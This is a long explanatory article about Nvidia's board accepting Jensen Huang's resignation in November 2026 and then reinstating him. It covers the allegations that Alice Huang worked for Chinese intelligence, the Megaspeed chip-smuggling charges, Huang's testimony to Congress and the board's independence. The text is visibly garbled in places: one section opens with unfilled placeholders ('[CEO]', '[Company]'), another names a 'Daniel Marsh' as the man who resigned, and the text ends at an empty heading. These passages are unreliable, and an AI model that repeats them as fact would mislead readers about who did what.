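# Nvidia's refusal to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, November 2026

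## Nvidia, Jensen Huang and the board before the scandal

Nvidia is an American company that designs the chips on which many of the largest AI developers train and run their models. Jensen Huang, its co-founder, led it for 33 years. He resigned in November 2026 after admitting an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a Chinese businesswoman whom US intelligence officials suspect of spying. China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations "entirely baseless", according to AFP's timeline *AI and spies* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board had unanimously accepted the resignation and did not intend to reinstate Huang. On 23 November the directors voted unanimously to bring him back, and Nvidia announced that they had first received input from senior levels of the US government.

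The president became involved in this decision partly because of the products Nvidia makes and partly because the US government decides which foreign customers may buy them. Presidents are rarely involved in personnel decisions at a single company.

### What Nvidia sells

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that does many simple calculations at once. The company says it invented the GPU in 1999, when the market was computer games. To draw a moving scene, a computer has to work out the colour of millions of dots at once. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, need much the same kind of arithmetic.

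AI developers use GPUs for training and inference. In training, the developer feeds a model huge quantities of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. In inference, the finished model answers users or carries out tasks for them. Inference continues for as long as people use the product, and NVIDIA (2026) told shareholders in its annual review that inference had overtaken training as the main workload.

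The company now sells whole systems as well as chips. A customer equipping a data centre, the warehouse-sized building where AI systems run, can buy racks in which GPUs, ordinary processors and networking gear work as one computer. Vera Rubin, the newest generation in 2026, followed Blackwell, which had followed Hopper.

Customers depend on Nvidia's software as well as its hardware. In 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, a programming model for writing code that runs on its GPUs. Much of the software that AI researchers use was built around CUDA, so developers who switch to another maker's chips have to adapt code that already works. Nvidia says programmers write for CUDA because so many machines run it, and customers buy those machines because so much software exists for them. This is a seller's account of its own product, and customers have alternatives. AMD sells competing GPUs, and Google and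 Amazon design their own AI chips. But Google and Amazon also buy heavily from Nvidia for their cloud businesses, which rent out computing power, and Nvidia lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI among the developers that build on its systems.

The sales figures are hard to reconcile with weak dependence. In the fiscal year that ended on 25 January 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $215.9 billion, 65% more than the year before. About nine-tenths of that, $193.7 billion, came from data centres, while gaming, the original business, brought in $16.0 billion. Growth then sped up. For the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice that of the same quarter of 2025 and more than half the total for the previous fiscal year. Net income for the quarter was $65.3 billion.

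Just over half of the quarter's data-centre revenue came from hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest cloud businesses, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing. Nvidia's supply commitments had meanwhile risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, so the company was planning for orders to keep growing. Nvidia had 24.2 billion shares in April 2026. At $187.67, the closing price on the last trading day of its fiscal year in January, those shares were worth about $4.5 trillion.

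### Huang's position

Huang was 63 in 2026. He holds electrical engineering degrees from Oregon State University and Stanford, and he worked at the chip companies LSI Logic and AMD before he co-founded Nvidia in 1993. He was its president, chief executive and a board member from the start.

Forlini (2026) wrote in *Nvidia’s new chairman Harvey Jones is a ‘charming elder statesman’* that Huang had been synonymous with the company until the day he left. Forlini also described an unusually flat organisation, in which up to 60 people at one point reported directly to Huang, and noted that Nvidia had no clear successor to him.

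Legally, Huang was easier to remove than some other founders. Each Nvidia share carries one vote, while the founders of several other technology companies hold shares with extra votes that let them outvote everyone else. Huang depended on the support of directors and shareholders, and he had plenty of support from shareholders. At the annual meeting in June 2026 he received 16.65 billion votes, more than any other director, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Shareholders Approve Simple Majority Voting Standard and Re-Elect Board*.

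His standing in Washington was newer. ABC News' *Timeline of the stunning fall of powerful Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) dates his first meeting with President Trump to 31 January 2025, at the White House, and describes him as a trusted ally who advised the president on AI. Huang visited the White House for events more than half a dozen times between January 2025 and October 2026. Trump appointed him to the 13-member President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on 25 March 2026, and in April Huang and his wife, Lori, attended the state dinner for King Charles.

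In May, Huang went to Beijing with Trump. He was not on the initial list of chief executives for the trip, but after news reports noted his absence, he joined the president's party in Alaska on the way to China.

### US export controls on AI chips

Export controls forbid companies to sell certain goods to some countries or buyers without a licence. The US Commerce Department runs the controls on AI chips. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China according to how powerful a chip is, on the grounds that the most capable ones could serve China's military. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fall below the limit, but in the spring of 2025 the government extended the controls to the H20 as well. Because of the new controls, Nvidia's formula for executive pay automatically lowered the top revenue goal for the year from $190 billion to $160 billion. A buyer in a permitted country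 can also take delivery of chips lawfully and then move them to a forbidden one, a practice called chip diversion. According to AFP, The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported suspicions of this kind about Megaspeed International, the Singapore-based data-centre company where Alice Huang was an executive.

On 8 December 2025 Trump loosened the controls, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for the US government receiving 25% of the sales. The H200, from the Hopper generation, was no longer Nvidia's best chip but was far more capable than the H20. Nvidia still did not come to rely on the Chinese market. In November 2026 the company forecast revenue of about $130 billion for its next quarter and assumed that none of it would come from data-centre computing products sold to China, according to secwatch.observer. The decision showed how much depended on Trump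 personally. He determined what Nvidia could sell to the world's second-largest economy, and on what terms, while Huang was advising him on technology.

### The board

Nvidia's board had eleven members when the scandal broke. Shareholders had re-elected ten of them in June 2026. The eleventh, Suzanne Nora Johnson, joined on 13 July, after Nvidia announced her appointment in May (NVIDIA, 2026).

| Director | Background | On the board since |
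|---|---|---|
| Tench Coxe | Former managing director of Sutter Hill Ventures, a venture capital firm | 1993 |
| Jensen Huang | President and chief executive of Nvidia | 1993 |
| Harvey Jones | Managing partner of Square Wave Ventures; former chief executive of Synopsys, which makes chip-design software | 1993 |
| Brooke Seawell | Venture partner at New Enterprise Associates | 1997 |
| Mark Stevens | Managing partner of S-Cubed Capital; formerly of Sequoia Capital | 2008 (and 1993 to 2006) |
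| Dawn Hudson | Former chief marketing officer of the National Football League | 2013 |
| Stephen Neal | Lawyer; chairman emeritus of the law firm Cooley | 2019 |
| John Dabiri | Professor of engineering at the California Institute of Technology | 2020 |
| Aarti Shah | Former chief information and digital officer of Eli Lilly | 2020 |
| Melissa Lora | Former president of Taco Bell International | 2023 |
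| Suzanne Nora Johnson | Former vice chairman of Goldman Sachs | 2026 |

Huang was the only executive on the board. Nasdaq, where Nvidia's shares trade, requires a majority of directors to be independent, meaning they have no relationship that would interfere with their judgment. The board had found that the nine other directors up for election in June were all independent. The eleventh director, Nora Johnson, was due to join the audit committee, whose members were all independent. On that basis, ten of the eleven directors were independent, and they were the only directors left when Huang resigned.

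Nvidia's board had no chair until November 2026, an arrangement the company said was meant to give every member an equal voice. Its lead independent director, Neal, could call meetings of the independent directors and ran board meetings when Huang was absent. On 11 November Nvidia announced Huang's departure, effective immediately, and the board made Jones the first chair in the company's history, according to secwatch.observer's *Jensen Huang resigns as NVIDIA CEO* (2026). Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim CEO.

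People dispute whether directors who meet the formal test are independent in practice. Forbes, which Forlini cites, lists Jones as a billionaire and attributes almost all of his fortune to his pay as an Nvidia director. Jones and Coxe had sat on the board since Nvidia was founded, and Seawell and Stevens for about three decades each. Nada Kakabadse, a professor of governance at Henley Business School, argues that directors stop being independent after eight years, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026). By November 2026, five of the ten outside directors had served longer than that.

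Nvidia had defended the mix in the proxy statement it sent to shareholders before the June vote. It argued that long-serving directors know the business and have overseen it through very different economic conditions, and noted that a third of the independent directors had joined since 2020. Kakabadse's limit is a rule of thumb, and Nasdaq imposes no such limit. Length of service is also a poor guide to how these directors would vote, since the same ten people first refused to take Huang back and then reinstated him.

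Shareholders who disliked either decision had some ways to act on it. Every director stands for election each year and needs more votes for than against. Investors who have held at least 3% of the shares for three years can nominate candidates for up to a fifth of the seats, or for two seats if that is more, but nominations for the 2027 meeting open only in late February. Shareholders can also call a special meeting. The board may make changes itself sooner. By 1 December, the news site Semafor had reported that Nvidia might add or replace directors (Pritchard, 2026, *NVIDIA's Board Is Reportedly Weighing a Shake-Up*).

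### Dates

The table dates the opening of the board's internal investigation to 8 November because NVIDIA published the statement that day and, two days later, referred to it as Sunday's announcement. AFP gives the date as 9 November.

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October | The New York Times reports that Huang was the target of a Chinese spy plot | AFP |
| 31 October | Trump voices support for Huang | AFP |
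| 8 November | The board announces an independent investigation after Huang acknowledges an affair | NVIDIA, AFP |
| 9 November | China's foreign ministry rejects the spying allegations | AFP |
| 9 November | Rosen Law Firm says it has filed a class action against Nvidia and Huang | AFP |
| 10 November | The independent directors hire Joon H. Kim and the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz to investigate | NVIDIA |
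| 11 November | Nvidia announces Huang's resignation, effective immediately; Kress becomes interim CEO and Jones chairman | NVIDIA, secwatch.observer |
| 12 November | Nvidia reports the resignation in a regulatory filing | secwatch.observer |
| 12 November | Trump says Tim Cook, the former head of Apple, should take over | AFP |
| 17 November | Jones says the board does not intend to reinstate Huang | Associated Press |
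| 23 November | The board reinstates Huang as president, chief executive and director | NVIDIA |
| 23 November | Senators Elizabeth Warren and Kirsten Gillibrand call for Huang and the board to answer to Congress | Associated Press |
| 1 December | Pritchard relays Semafor's report of possible changes to the board | Pritchard |

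## The allegations about Alice Huang, Megaspeed and diverted chips

Jensen Huang lost his job over a scandal involving three separate claims. US officials, mostly speaking anonymously, said that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. Officials and members of Congress worried that she had obtained information or favours through Jensen Huang. US investigators also suspected that Megaspeed, the company she ran, had moved Nvidia chips to China in breach of export controls. Any one of these claims could be true without the others. For example, Megaspeed could have smuggled chips even if Alice Huang had no link to a spy agency, and a spy could have spent years around Jensen Huang without learning anything useful.

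The two claims also rest on different evidence. By 8 December 2026 prosecutors had put the smuggling claim in an indictment. The spying claim still depended on classified intelligence, and much of the public detail about the relationship came from Jensen Huang, under oath.

### The New York Times report

The Times published its story on 29 October. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026), US officials already suspected Alice Huang of helping China get round the limits on advanced chips. They concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset passing information to Beijing, and their surveillance showed that she had developed a close relationship with Jensen Huang. She is a Chinese citizen and also goes by the name Huang Le.

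In intelligence work, an asset is someone who gives a spy agency information or other help. Assets are usually not on the agency's staff, and some are unpaid. The word can cover both a trained agent sent to befriend a particular executive and a businesswoman who answers questions from her own country's officials, so calling Alice Huang an asset leaves open how she came to know Jensen Huang.

The Times relied on people briefed on the surveillance, who spoke anonymously because the findings were classified, and on other officials, industry executives and analysts. A briefing is a second-hand account of intelligence, and outsiders cannot check what the agencies heard or how they interpreted it. The agencies may have had direct knowledge of some meetings, since Jensen Huang met Alice Huang several times while she was under US surveillance, according to *Suspected Chinese intelligence asset gained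 access to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Revell, 2026). The Times also reported that the surveillance was continuing and that companies affiliated with her had kept buying Nvidia chips in 2026.

Nvidia first described Jensen Huang's dealings with Alice Huang as "not unusual or unexpected" for a chief executive who talks to thousands of customer executives a year. It also said it was confident that the government would tell it about anyone who threatened American industry. Ten days later the company opened its internal investigation, after Jensen Huang acknowledged to the board that he had been intimate with her, according to PBS News' *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy* (2026). The first statement did not mention the intimate relationship, though whoever drafted it may not have known.

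Megaspeed told the Times that its "current leadership" took the matter extremely seriously, and that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate and told the US government it would cooperate. Neither Alice Huang nor Megaspeed answered a request for comment from the American broadcaster ABC, according to its report *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026).

### The briefings to Trump

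The Times also reported that Trump had learned of the findings about a year earlier and chosen to do nothing. It described him as wary of disrupting Nvidia's chip sales, which were helping to drive the economy and the stock market, and of further complicating trade with China.

In its timeline of 12 November, ABC News reported two briefings and a classified memo, with a description of its sources for each.

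| Date | What ABC News reported | Its sources |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Trump hears that Huang is having an affair with a woman thought to work for Chinese intelligence, and takes no action | A US official and sources briefed on the matter |
| Spring 2026 | A classified memo warns top administration officials that Huang is close to a woman whom intelligence officials believe to be a spy | Sources familiar with the matter |
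| 12 May 2026 | Secretary of State Marco Rubio shows Trump intelligence on the relationship aboard Air Force One | A US official and two sources familiar with the matter |

ABC's accounts of the memo and the May briefing confirmed earlier reporting in the Times. This is decent evidence that the briefings took place and that officials believed what they told the president, but much weaker evidence that they were right. The two newsrooms may have spoken to some of the same people, and both were describing the same intelligence. The wording also shifted. The Times wrote of a "close relationship" in October, while ABC, writing after Huang's admission, said officials had told Trump of an affair a year earlier.

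Trump stayed close to Huang after each briefing. In December 2025 he allowed H200 sales to China, and in March 2026 he appointed Huang to his technology council. Shortly after Rubio's briefing, Huang joined the president's party on the way to Beijing. In September Huang was a guest at the White House state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Trump may have found the intelligence unconvincing, or he may have believed it but cared more about chip sales. The second explanation is closer to the Times' account. ABC News noted that Trump also owned Nvidia shares.

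Nobody in government seems to have warned Jensen Huang about Alice Huang. He later testified that he had never received a counterintelligence debriefing about her. If that is correct, Nvidia was wrong, at least in this case, to be confident that the government would let it know. Officials may have kept quiet because a warning might have exposed the surveillance.

### Whether Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence

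The main evidence is the assessment by US spy agencies. On 8 December the Times added that several Megaspeed executives had been in direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, attributed the new report to US intelligence sources. Contact is a more concrete claim than the label "asset", and a record of a call or a meeting could in principle support it. But it is also a weaker claim, because an executive may meet security officials at their insistence. The public also cannot see the evidence behind the new report.

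Other evidence is circumstantial. News reports have described Alice Huang's husband as having significant ties to the Chinese government. Members of Congress have also pointed to China's national security laws. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) describes these laws as forcing every Chinese national to comply with the Communist Party's demands. If the committee is right, any Chinese executive who deals with Nvidia could come under pressure to report back. That is a reason for Nvidia to be careful with all of them, but it does not help establish whether Alice Huang in particular was reporting back.

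The Justice Department has been more guarded than the officials who spoke to the Times. In November, Attorney General Todd Blanche told reporters that the department was "investigating or looking at it" but had not reached any conclusion about whether Alice Huang was a Chinese spy (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). The two positions are compatible, because intelligence agencies give the government their best judgment, often from intercepted messages they would not want to reveal in court, while prosecutors have to prove a specific crime beyond reasonable doubt. Still, the attorney general would not publicly repeat a conclusion that officials had apparently been confident enough to warn the president about a year earlier.

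On 30 October Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, called the reports "baseless and purely slanderous smears against China". The ministry rejected them again at its briefing on 9 November, as PBS News reported in *China dismisses claims of spy plot involving Nvidia CEO Huang* (2026). Governments deny spying whether or not they have done it, so these denials are weak evidence that the claim is false.

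Jensen Huang said under oath that it had never crossed his mind that Alice Huang was "a Chinese intelligence agent or asset or spy". He could have been sincere and still have been a target, since people sometimes give information to a spy without realising it.

So it is fairly well established that US agencies regarded Alice Huang as a source for Beijing. Whether she was one remains unproven.

### Huang's testimony to Congress

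On 1 December, members of two House committees, Foreign Affairs and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, questioned Huang behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours in a transcribed interview. On 3 December, he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee in a hearing that was broadcast live.

The House committees released a redacted, 253-page transcript on 4 December, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). The legal writer Bower (2026) posted a copy in *What Jensen Huang Told Congress Behind Closed Doors* and noted that the committee chairmen had counted the 138 uses of "I do not recall" themselves. The chairmen also counted 122 instances of "I don't know", which brings the average to about one such answer per page.

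The count includes questions that few people could answer, but also some that a chief executive should be able to. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang did not know or recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue they brought in, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, or what checks Nvidia had made on it or on Alice Huang. The head of a company with Nvidia's sales might well not remember one customer's figures, but by December Huang had lost his job for 12 days over this customer and had known for weeks that the committees would ask about it.

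The two chairmen, Brian Mast of Foreign Affairs and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee, are Republicans, but they have been much harsher about Huang than the president has. They accused him of "a willful blindness to his role in our national security", and in the same statement called on Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year. Their summaries therefore serve a legislative campaign as well as an inquiry, and on at least one point, his devices, they go further than NPR's account of his answers.

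### Whether she obtained information or favours through Huang

The Times reported that Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing. It raised the possibility that some of it concerned Trump's thinking on chips, which Jensen Huang was in a position to know, and asked whether she could also be gathering information about Nvidia. Nvidia replied that customers such as Megaspeed received ordinary business information, with no trade secrets and nothing relevant to national security. That reply covers only what Nvidia gives customers through its normal channels and cannot account for what a chief executive might say in private.

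According to NPR, Jensen Huang testified that he and Alice Huang had both a business relationship and an intimate one. He told members that they had met for sex a few times and that he regretted it. According to the House committee's summary, he described "sporadic" communication from late 2023 until a few months before the interview. The first known photograph of the two together dates from 7 June 2024, when they sat side by side at the Computex trade show in Taipei. On 22 May 2025 a Taiwanese television channel filmed them leaving a restaurant in Taipei after a dinner that he had hosted.

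The most specific concern is about Jensen Huang's devices. Members asked him whether Alice Huang had ever had unmonitored access to them, and he answered, "I do not believe so." They then asked whether he had ever fallen asleep in a room with her while his devices were there. He said he believed this had happened in Shanghai in 2024.

The committee's summary describes this as unmonitored access, at least once, to a smartphone and a PC holding sensitive, nonpublic business information. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say*, wrote more cautiously that Jensen Huang had left devices with company data where a suspected spy had access to them. According to NPR, he conceded that the devices were in the room while he slept. To get anything from them, she would have had to unlock them or tamper with them without his noticing. A security officer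 would treat leaving them there as a serious lapse and examine the devices, but the lapse shows only that she had one opportunity to take information.

Jensen Huang denied that Alice Huang had sought political favours. He testified that she had never lobbied him to oppose tighter export controls, or to press Trump to allow sales of the H200 or the more advanced Blackwell chips to China, and had never asked what he and the president discussed. He also said he had never asked her or her husband to introduce him to Chinese officials or to help with regulators in China. According to the committee, he said he did not know her husband.

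Jensen Huang's lobbying for the H200 decision is very weak evidence about whether Alice Huang influenced him, because Nvidia had a strong reason of its own to want the decision. It had lost sales in the world's second-largest economy, and any chief executive in his place would have asked for them back. The decision is still the obvious favour to look for, since China gained from it and ABC News credits him with persuading the president. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, suggested a different explanation, pointing out that Nvidia had given $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project a month before the decision. Jensen Huang said the two were unrelated.

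Written records might settle some of this, but they may be incomplete. Huang testified that he routinely deleted his messages, and he could not recall whether he had deleted those he exchanged with the president. Investigators may therefore be unable to confirm or disprove his denials. Deleting messages is common among executives and does not show that he was hiding anything.

Jensen Huang said that at various times he had held a security clearance, which is the government's permission to see classified information. People with clearances have to report certain personal contacts, because a secret relationship can expose them to blackmail. Huang did not recall what kind of clearance he had held, whether it was still active, whether he had received training for it or whether he had told the government about his extramarital relationships. If he held an active clearance while seeing Alice Huang,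 he may have broken its terms even if she learned nothing from him.

Megaspeed might also have received commercial favours, such as early access to scarce chips or lighter checks on where they were going. Jensen Huang did not recall what checks Nvidia made, so this remains possible. But there is some evidence against it. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and Huang told the Senate committee that his relationship with Alice Huang continued after that, and after he learned that the authorities in Singapore had detained her. The relationship therefore did not protect Megaspeed's supply of chips. He told the House that he learned of the decision to stop sales only afterwards.

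### How chips sold to a Singapore firm can serve Chinese users

Nvidia rarely delivers a working machine to the person who will use it. It sells GPUs to manufacturers, which build them into servers and sell the servers to cloud companies, resellers and other businesses. Cloud companies have customers of their own. Huang told the House that this left "too many points of leakages", and he told the Senate that diversion probably happened at the level of Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer".

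A cloud company in Singapore could serve Chinese users in two main ways. It could install servers in a data centre in a permitted country and let customers in China use them over the internet. This might break other rules, but it is not chip diversion, because the chips do not enter China. Alternatively, the company could have the servers shipped on to China, as US prosecutors say happened.

Smugglers who physically divert servers need a cover story, because server makers and the US government both ask where the machines are going. A buyer can order through a front company so that the real customer's name never appears. The government relies mainly on end-use checks, in which officials visit the stated location to confirm that the equipment is there. Smugglers can defeat a careless check by showing inspectors something that looks right. ChinaTechNews.com's *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged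 with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) reports a Justice Department allegation that the accused kept "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas, to show inspectors after the real servers had gone to China.

### The criminal inquiry into Megaspeed

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives a short chronology of the case. It was published on 17 November, the day the board refused to reinstate Jensen Huang. The Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025, the month of the filmed dinner in Taipei, the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month Commerce Department agents and Singaporean police also carried out an end-use check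 at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the statement calls its CEO. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The statement gives no results from the end-use check, and it refers to any criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Its tone is also defensive, as the departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting and listed 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump. Its chronology still shows that officials were looking into Megaspeed long before the public had heard of Alice Huang, and that Nvidia cut the company off within weeks of a government request for records.

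Three weeks later prosecutors made their first public accusation involving Megaspeed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges on 8 December against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen. The superseding indictment replaces one from March 2026 that charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, whom prosecutors describe as a sales manager at the same manufacturer. Oreskovic reported that the new indictment does not name Super Micro.

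Prosecutors say Shao paid for servers containing Nvidia GPUs on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, arranged the servers' shipment to China and used companies he controlled to hide who the orders were for. They also say some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, listed three charges against Shao, for conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the US government. The combined maximum sentence is 30 years.

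ChinaTechNews.com values the servers in the alleged scheme at around $2.5 billion. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) puts the number of servers at more than 1,000. If both figures covered the same shipments, the servers could have cost up to $2.5 million each. That is a lot for a single machine, so the figures may well describe different parts of the case. Neither figure shows how much went through Megaspeed.

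For Nvidia, $2.5 billion is a small sum, equal to about 1.3% of its data-centre revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Nvidia would also have received only part of it, because some of the price of a server goes to the company that builds it. The quantity of chips would have mattered more to buyers in China who had no legal way to get them.

No court has yet tested these allegations. Liaw is awaiting trial. Chang and Shao are fugitives, so a jury may not hear the evidence about Shao's work for Megaspeed for a long time, unless it comes out at Liaw's trial. Neither Megaspeed nor Alice Huang is among the three defendants, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Even so, the smuggling claim, unlike the other two, now has named prosecutors who have committed themselves to specific allegations and will have to prove them.

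Huang testified that Nvidia's own visits to Megaspeed sites had found no evidence to support the smuggling claims. That finding is less reassuring if the allegation about dummy servers is true, because the replicas were meant to pass such inspections. It is unclear whether anyone used them at a site that Nvidia visited.

Huang's explanations of the no-sell decision are also hard to reconcile. He told the House on 1 December that he did not know the reason for it. Two days later, according to the headline of a Fortune article that Oreskovic links to, he said that Nvidia had blacklisted Megaspeed because it would not open some boxes. He may have asked his staff in between. The explanation is plausible, since an inspector cannot confirm that a closed box holds the chips on the invoice. But if that was the reason, Nvidia had grounds for suspicion in 2025, whatever its site visits had found.

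A no-sell list also works only if it covers the right companies. The Times had reported that businesses affiliated with Alice Huang were still buying Nvidia chips in 2026, after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed itself. Jensen Huang did not know whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries.

His position on diversion in general has changed. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In the House interview he said he had seen reports of chip smuggling and did not deny them, and he called it a "complex problem". The committee says it asked him many times whether he stood by the 2025 remark, and that he pointed to Nvidia's compliance procedures in response.

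He repeatedly referred members to Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, as the person responsible for export compliance, customer checks and dealings with government agencies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee scheduled an interview with Teter for 2 December. Teter is probably the better witness on Megaspeed, because he supervised the part of the company that made the disputed decisions.

Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Huang of taking part in the smuggling. On 23 November, the day of the reversal, Trump cited Blanche as confirming that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, according to Huamani and Madhani. The administration had given the board a similar assurance before it voted. Blanche's statement covers only Huang and the evidence the government held on that date, when the investigation of Megaspeed was still under way. It also covers only crimes, and a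 chief executive can be careless, or act in ways a board would not tolerate, without committing one.

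## How Huang's resignation came about

[CEO] resigned on 11 November 2026, three days after [Company]'s directors publicly declared their confidence in him. He had already confessed to an affair by then, so the affair alone cannot explain why they let him go. During those three days, a second allegation appeared, about an executive who worked for him.

### A year of denials

The Times first asked Nvidia about Alice Huang in September 2025, while preparing an article on Megaspeed. The newspaper later reconstructed what followed from conversations with more than 100 people, in an account that Business Standard also published as *The secret Jensen Huang kept for more than a year* (2026). According to this account, Jensen Huang did not deny knowing her but objected to the suggestion that they were close. His daughter Madison, who acted as his chief of staff, pressed the communications team to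 push back hard, and a crisis communications firm also helped. The company insisted that his relationship with Alice Huang was only a business one, and he kept to that story for 13 months.

Bloomberg's reconstruction, which The Straits Times carried as *Whatever. I don’t care* (2026), is similar. Huang told friends and colleagues that he had not been unfaithful to his wife, and he had said the same inside the company since late 2025. In one of his last interviews before resigning, he called the relationship "all completely normal and not unusual".

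Accounts differ on whom he misled. According to Wired, as summarised in The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang* (2026), the directors asked him about Alice Huang after the Times' first report, and he denied anything improper for a year. A headline in Business Standard named Nvidia's top lawyer as the person he misled. Both accounts may be true. Lying to the directors would be more serious, because they supervise the chief executive and rely on what he tells them. Megaspeed had also bought more than $2 billion of Nvidia technology.

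The denials ended after Friday 6 November, when the Financial Times cited US officials as saying that the relationship had been romantic. Bloomberg reported that Tim Teter, the general counsel, went to Huang's house to confront him, and that Huang confessed. The Times also reported that Huang confessed to Teter that weekend.

### The investigation and the apology

Bloomberg reported that most directors still did not want to take a public position. Teter, who was also the board's secretary, told them they had to act. On Sunday 8 November Nvidia published a statement from the board and an email from Huang to staff. AFP's timeline has a later date, probably because it was written in Tokyo, where it was already Monday.

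Nvidia announced an independent investigation in response to news reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. A committee of independent directors would oversee it, with help from outside lawyers. The board said it had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets "were compromised", and that it had confidence in Huang and his team. Two days later the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting U.S. attorney in Manhattan, to lead the investigation.

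The board described this as an inquiry into spying. Its statement did not mention the affair, the company's code of conduct or the year of denials. The directors may have given Kim wider instructions in private, but they had not publicly asked anyone to find out whether Huang had lied to his colleagues or had other relationships at work.

YAC News' *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026) criticised the directors for vouching for him before hiring an investigator. It also pointed out that Harvey Jones, who became chairman on 11 November, sat on the committees that handle investigations. The first criticism is fair, because the directors could have announced an investigation without predicting its result. They did, however, promise to examine all available information, and their words "no reason to believe" describe only what they knew that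 Sunday.

Huang apologized in the email. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admits affair, board to launch investigation*, quoted from a draft that the news site Axios had obtained, and Nvidia posted the final text the same day as *A Message to Our Company*. In it, Huang wrote "I was unfaithful to my wife", said there was no excuse for what he had done, and told colleagues, directors and shareholders that they deserved better from him. He did not name Alice Huang, say how many relationships there had been, or mention having denied the affair to people at Nvidia. He did not offer to step down, and said he was fully committed to the company and would work to win back its confidence.

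### The report of a second relationship

On Wednesday 11 November, the Times reported in *Jensen Huang's Nvidia future in limbo amid reported second affair* (Hanson, 2026) that Huang had also had a relationship with Kimberly Powell, Nvidia's vice president of health care, who reported to him. Five people who had worked at Nvidia described the relationship to the newspaper. Two of them said that someone had filmed the pair being affectionate at a hotel in San Jose in March, during Nvidia's developer conference. Three people briefed on the episode said that Huang's security staff had isolated the person who filmed it and offered them a nondisclosure agreement.

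The Times had not seen the video. When its reporter phoned Huang, he objected to being contacted directly and ended the call. Powell did not immediately respond to the newspaper. Newsweek could not confirm the video's existence or the other details (Cameron, 2026, *Who is Kimberly Powell?*).

Five sources are a lot for a story like this, but all are anonymous, and readers cannot tell how each of them knew. The claim about the nondisclosure agreement has fewer sources, who had only been briefed on what happened. If that claim is true, a board would have a separate reason for concern, because the chief executive's security staff would have been helping him hide a possible breach of company rules.

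### How many relationships Huang admitted

When Daniel Marsh resigned, he had acknowledged one relationship with an identified person, though news reports often refer to his "two affairs" as if he had admitted both.

| Relationship | Did she report to Huang? | Basis for the claim | Had Huang admitted it when he resigned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice Huang, an executive at a customer | No | US officials; Huang himself | Yes, to Teter and the board. He confirmed it under oath in December |
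| Kimberly Powell, an Nvidia vice president | Yes | Five anonymous people, cited by the Times | Not in public |
| Other women employed at Nvidia | Unclear | Wired's anonymous sources, as summarised by The Korea Daily | Not in public |

Some of the confusion comes from the wording of his email, which said he was unfaithful but did not make clear whether he meant one relationship or several. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) went further than the email by referring to his "admission to extramarital affairs", in the plural.

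The evidence for a third relationship is very weak. It comes from a phrase in The Korea Daily about relationships with "female corporate employees", in a short English version of a Korean article about a Wired report. The plural could easily have been introduced by mistake in translating or summarizing.

Huang's remarks after his return do not establish the number either. On 24 November he told staff that he had violated some of the code of conduct and made "some terrible mistakes", according to one person who spoke to Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia's Huang said he violated code of conduct, source says*, 2026). A secret relationship with either a customer's executive or a subordinate could break the code.

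### The night of 11 November

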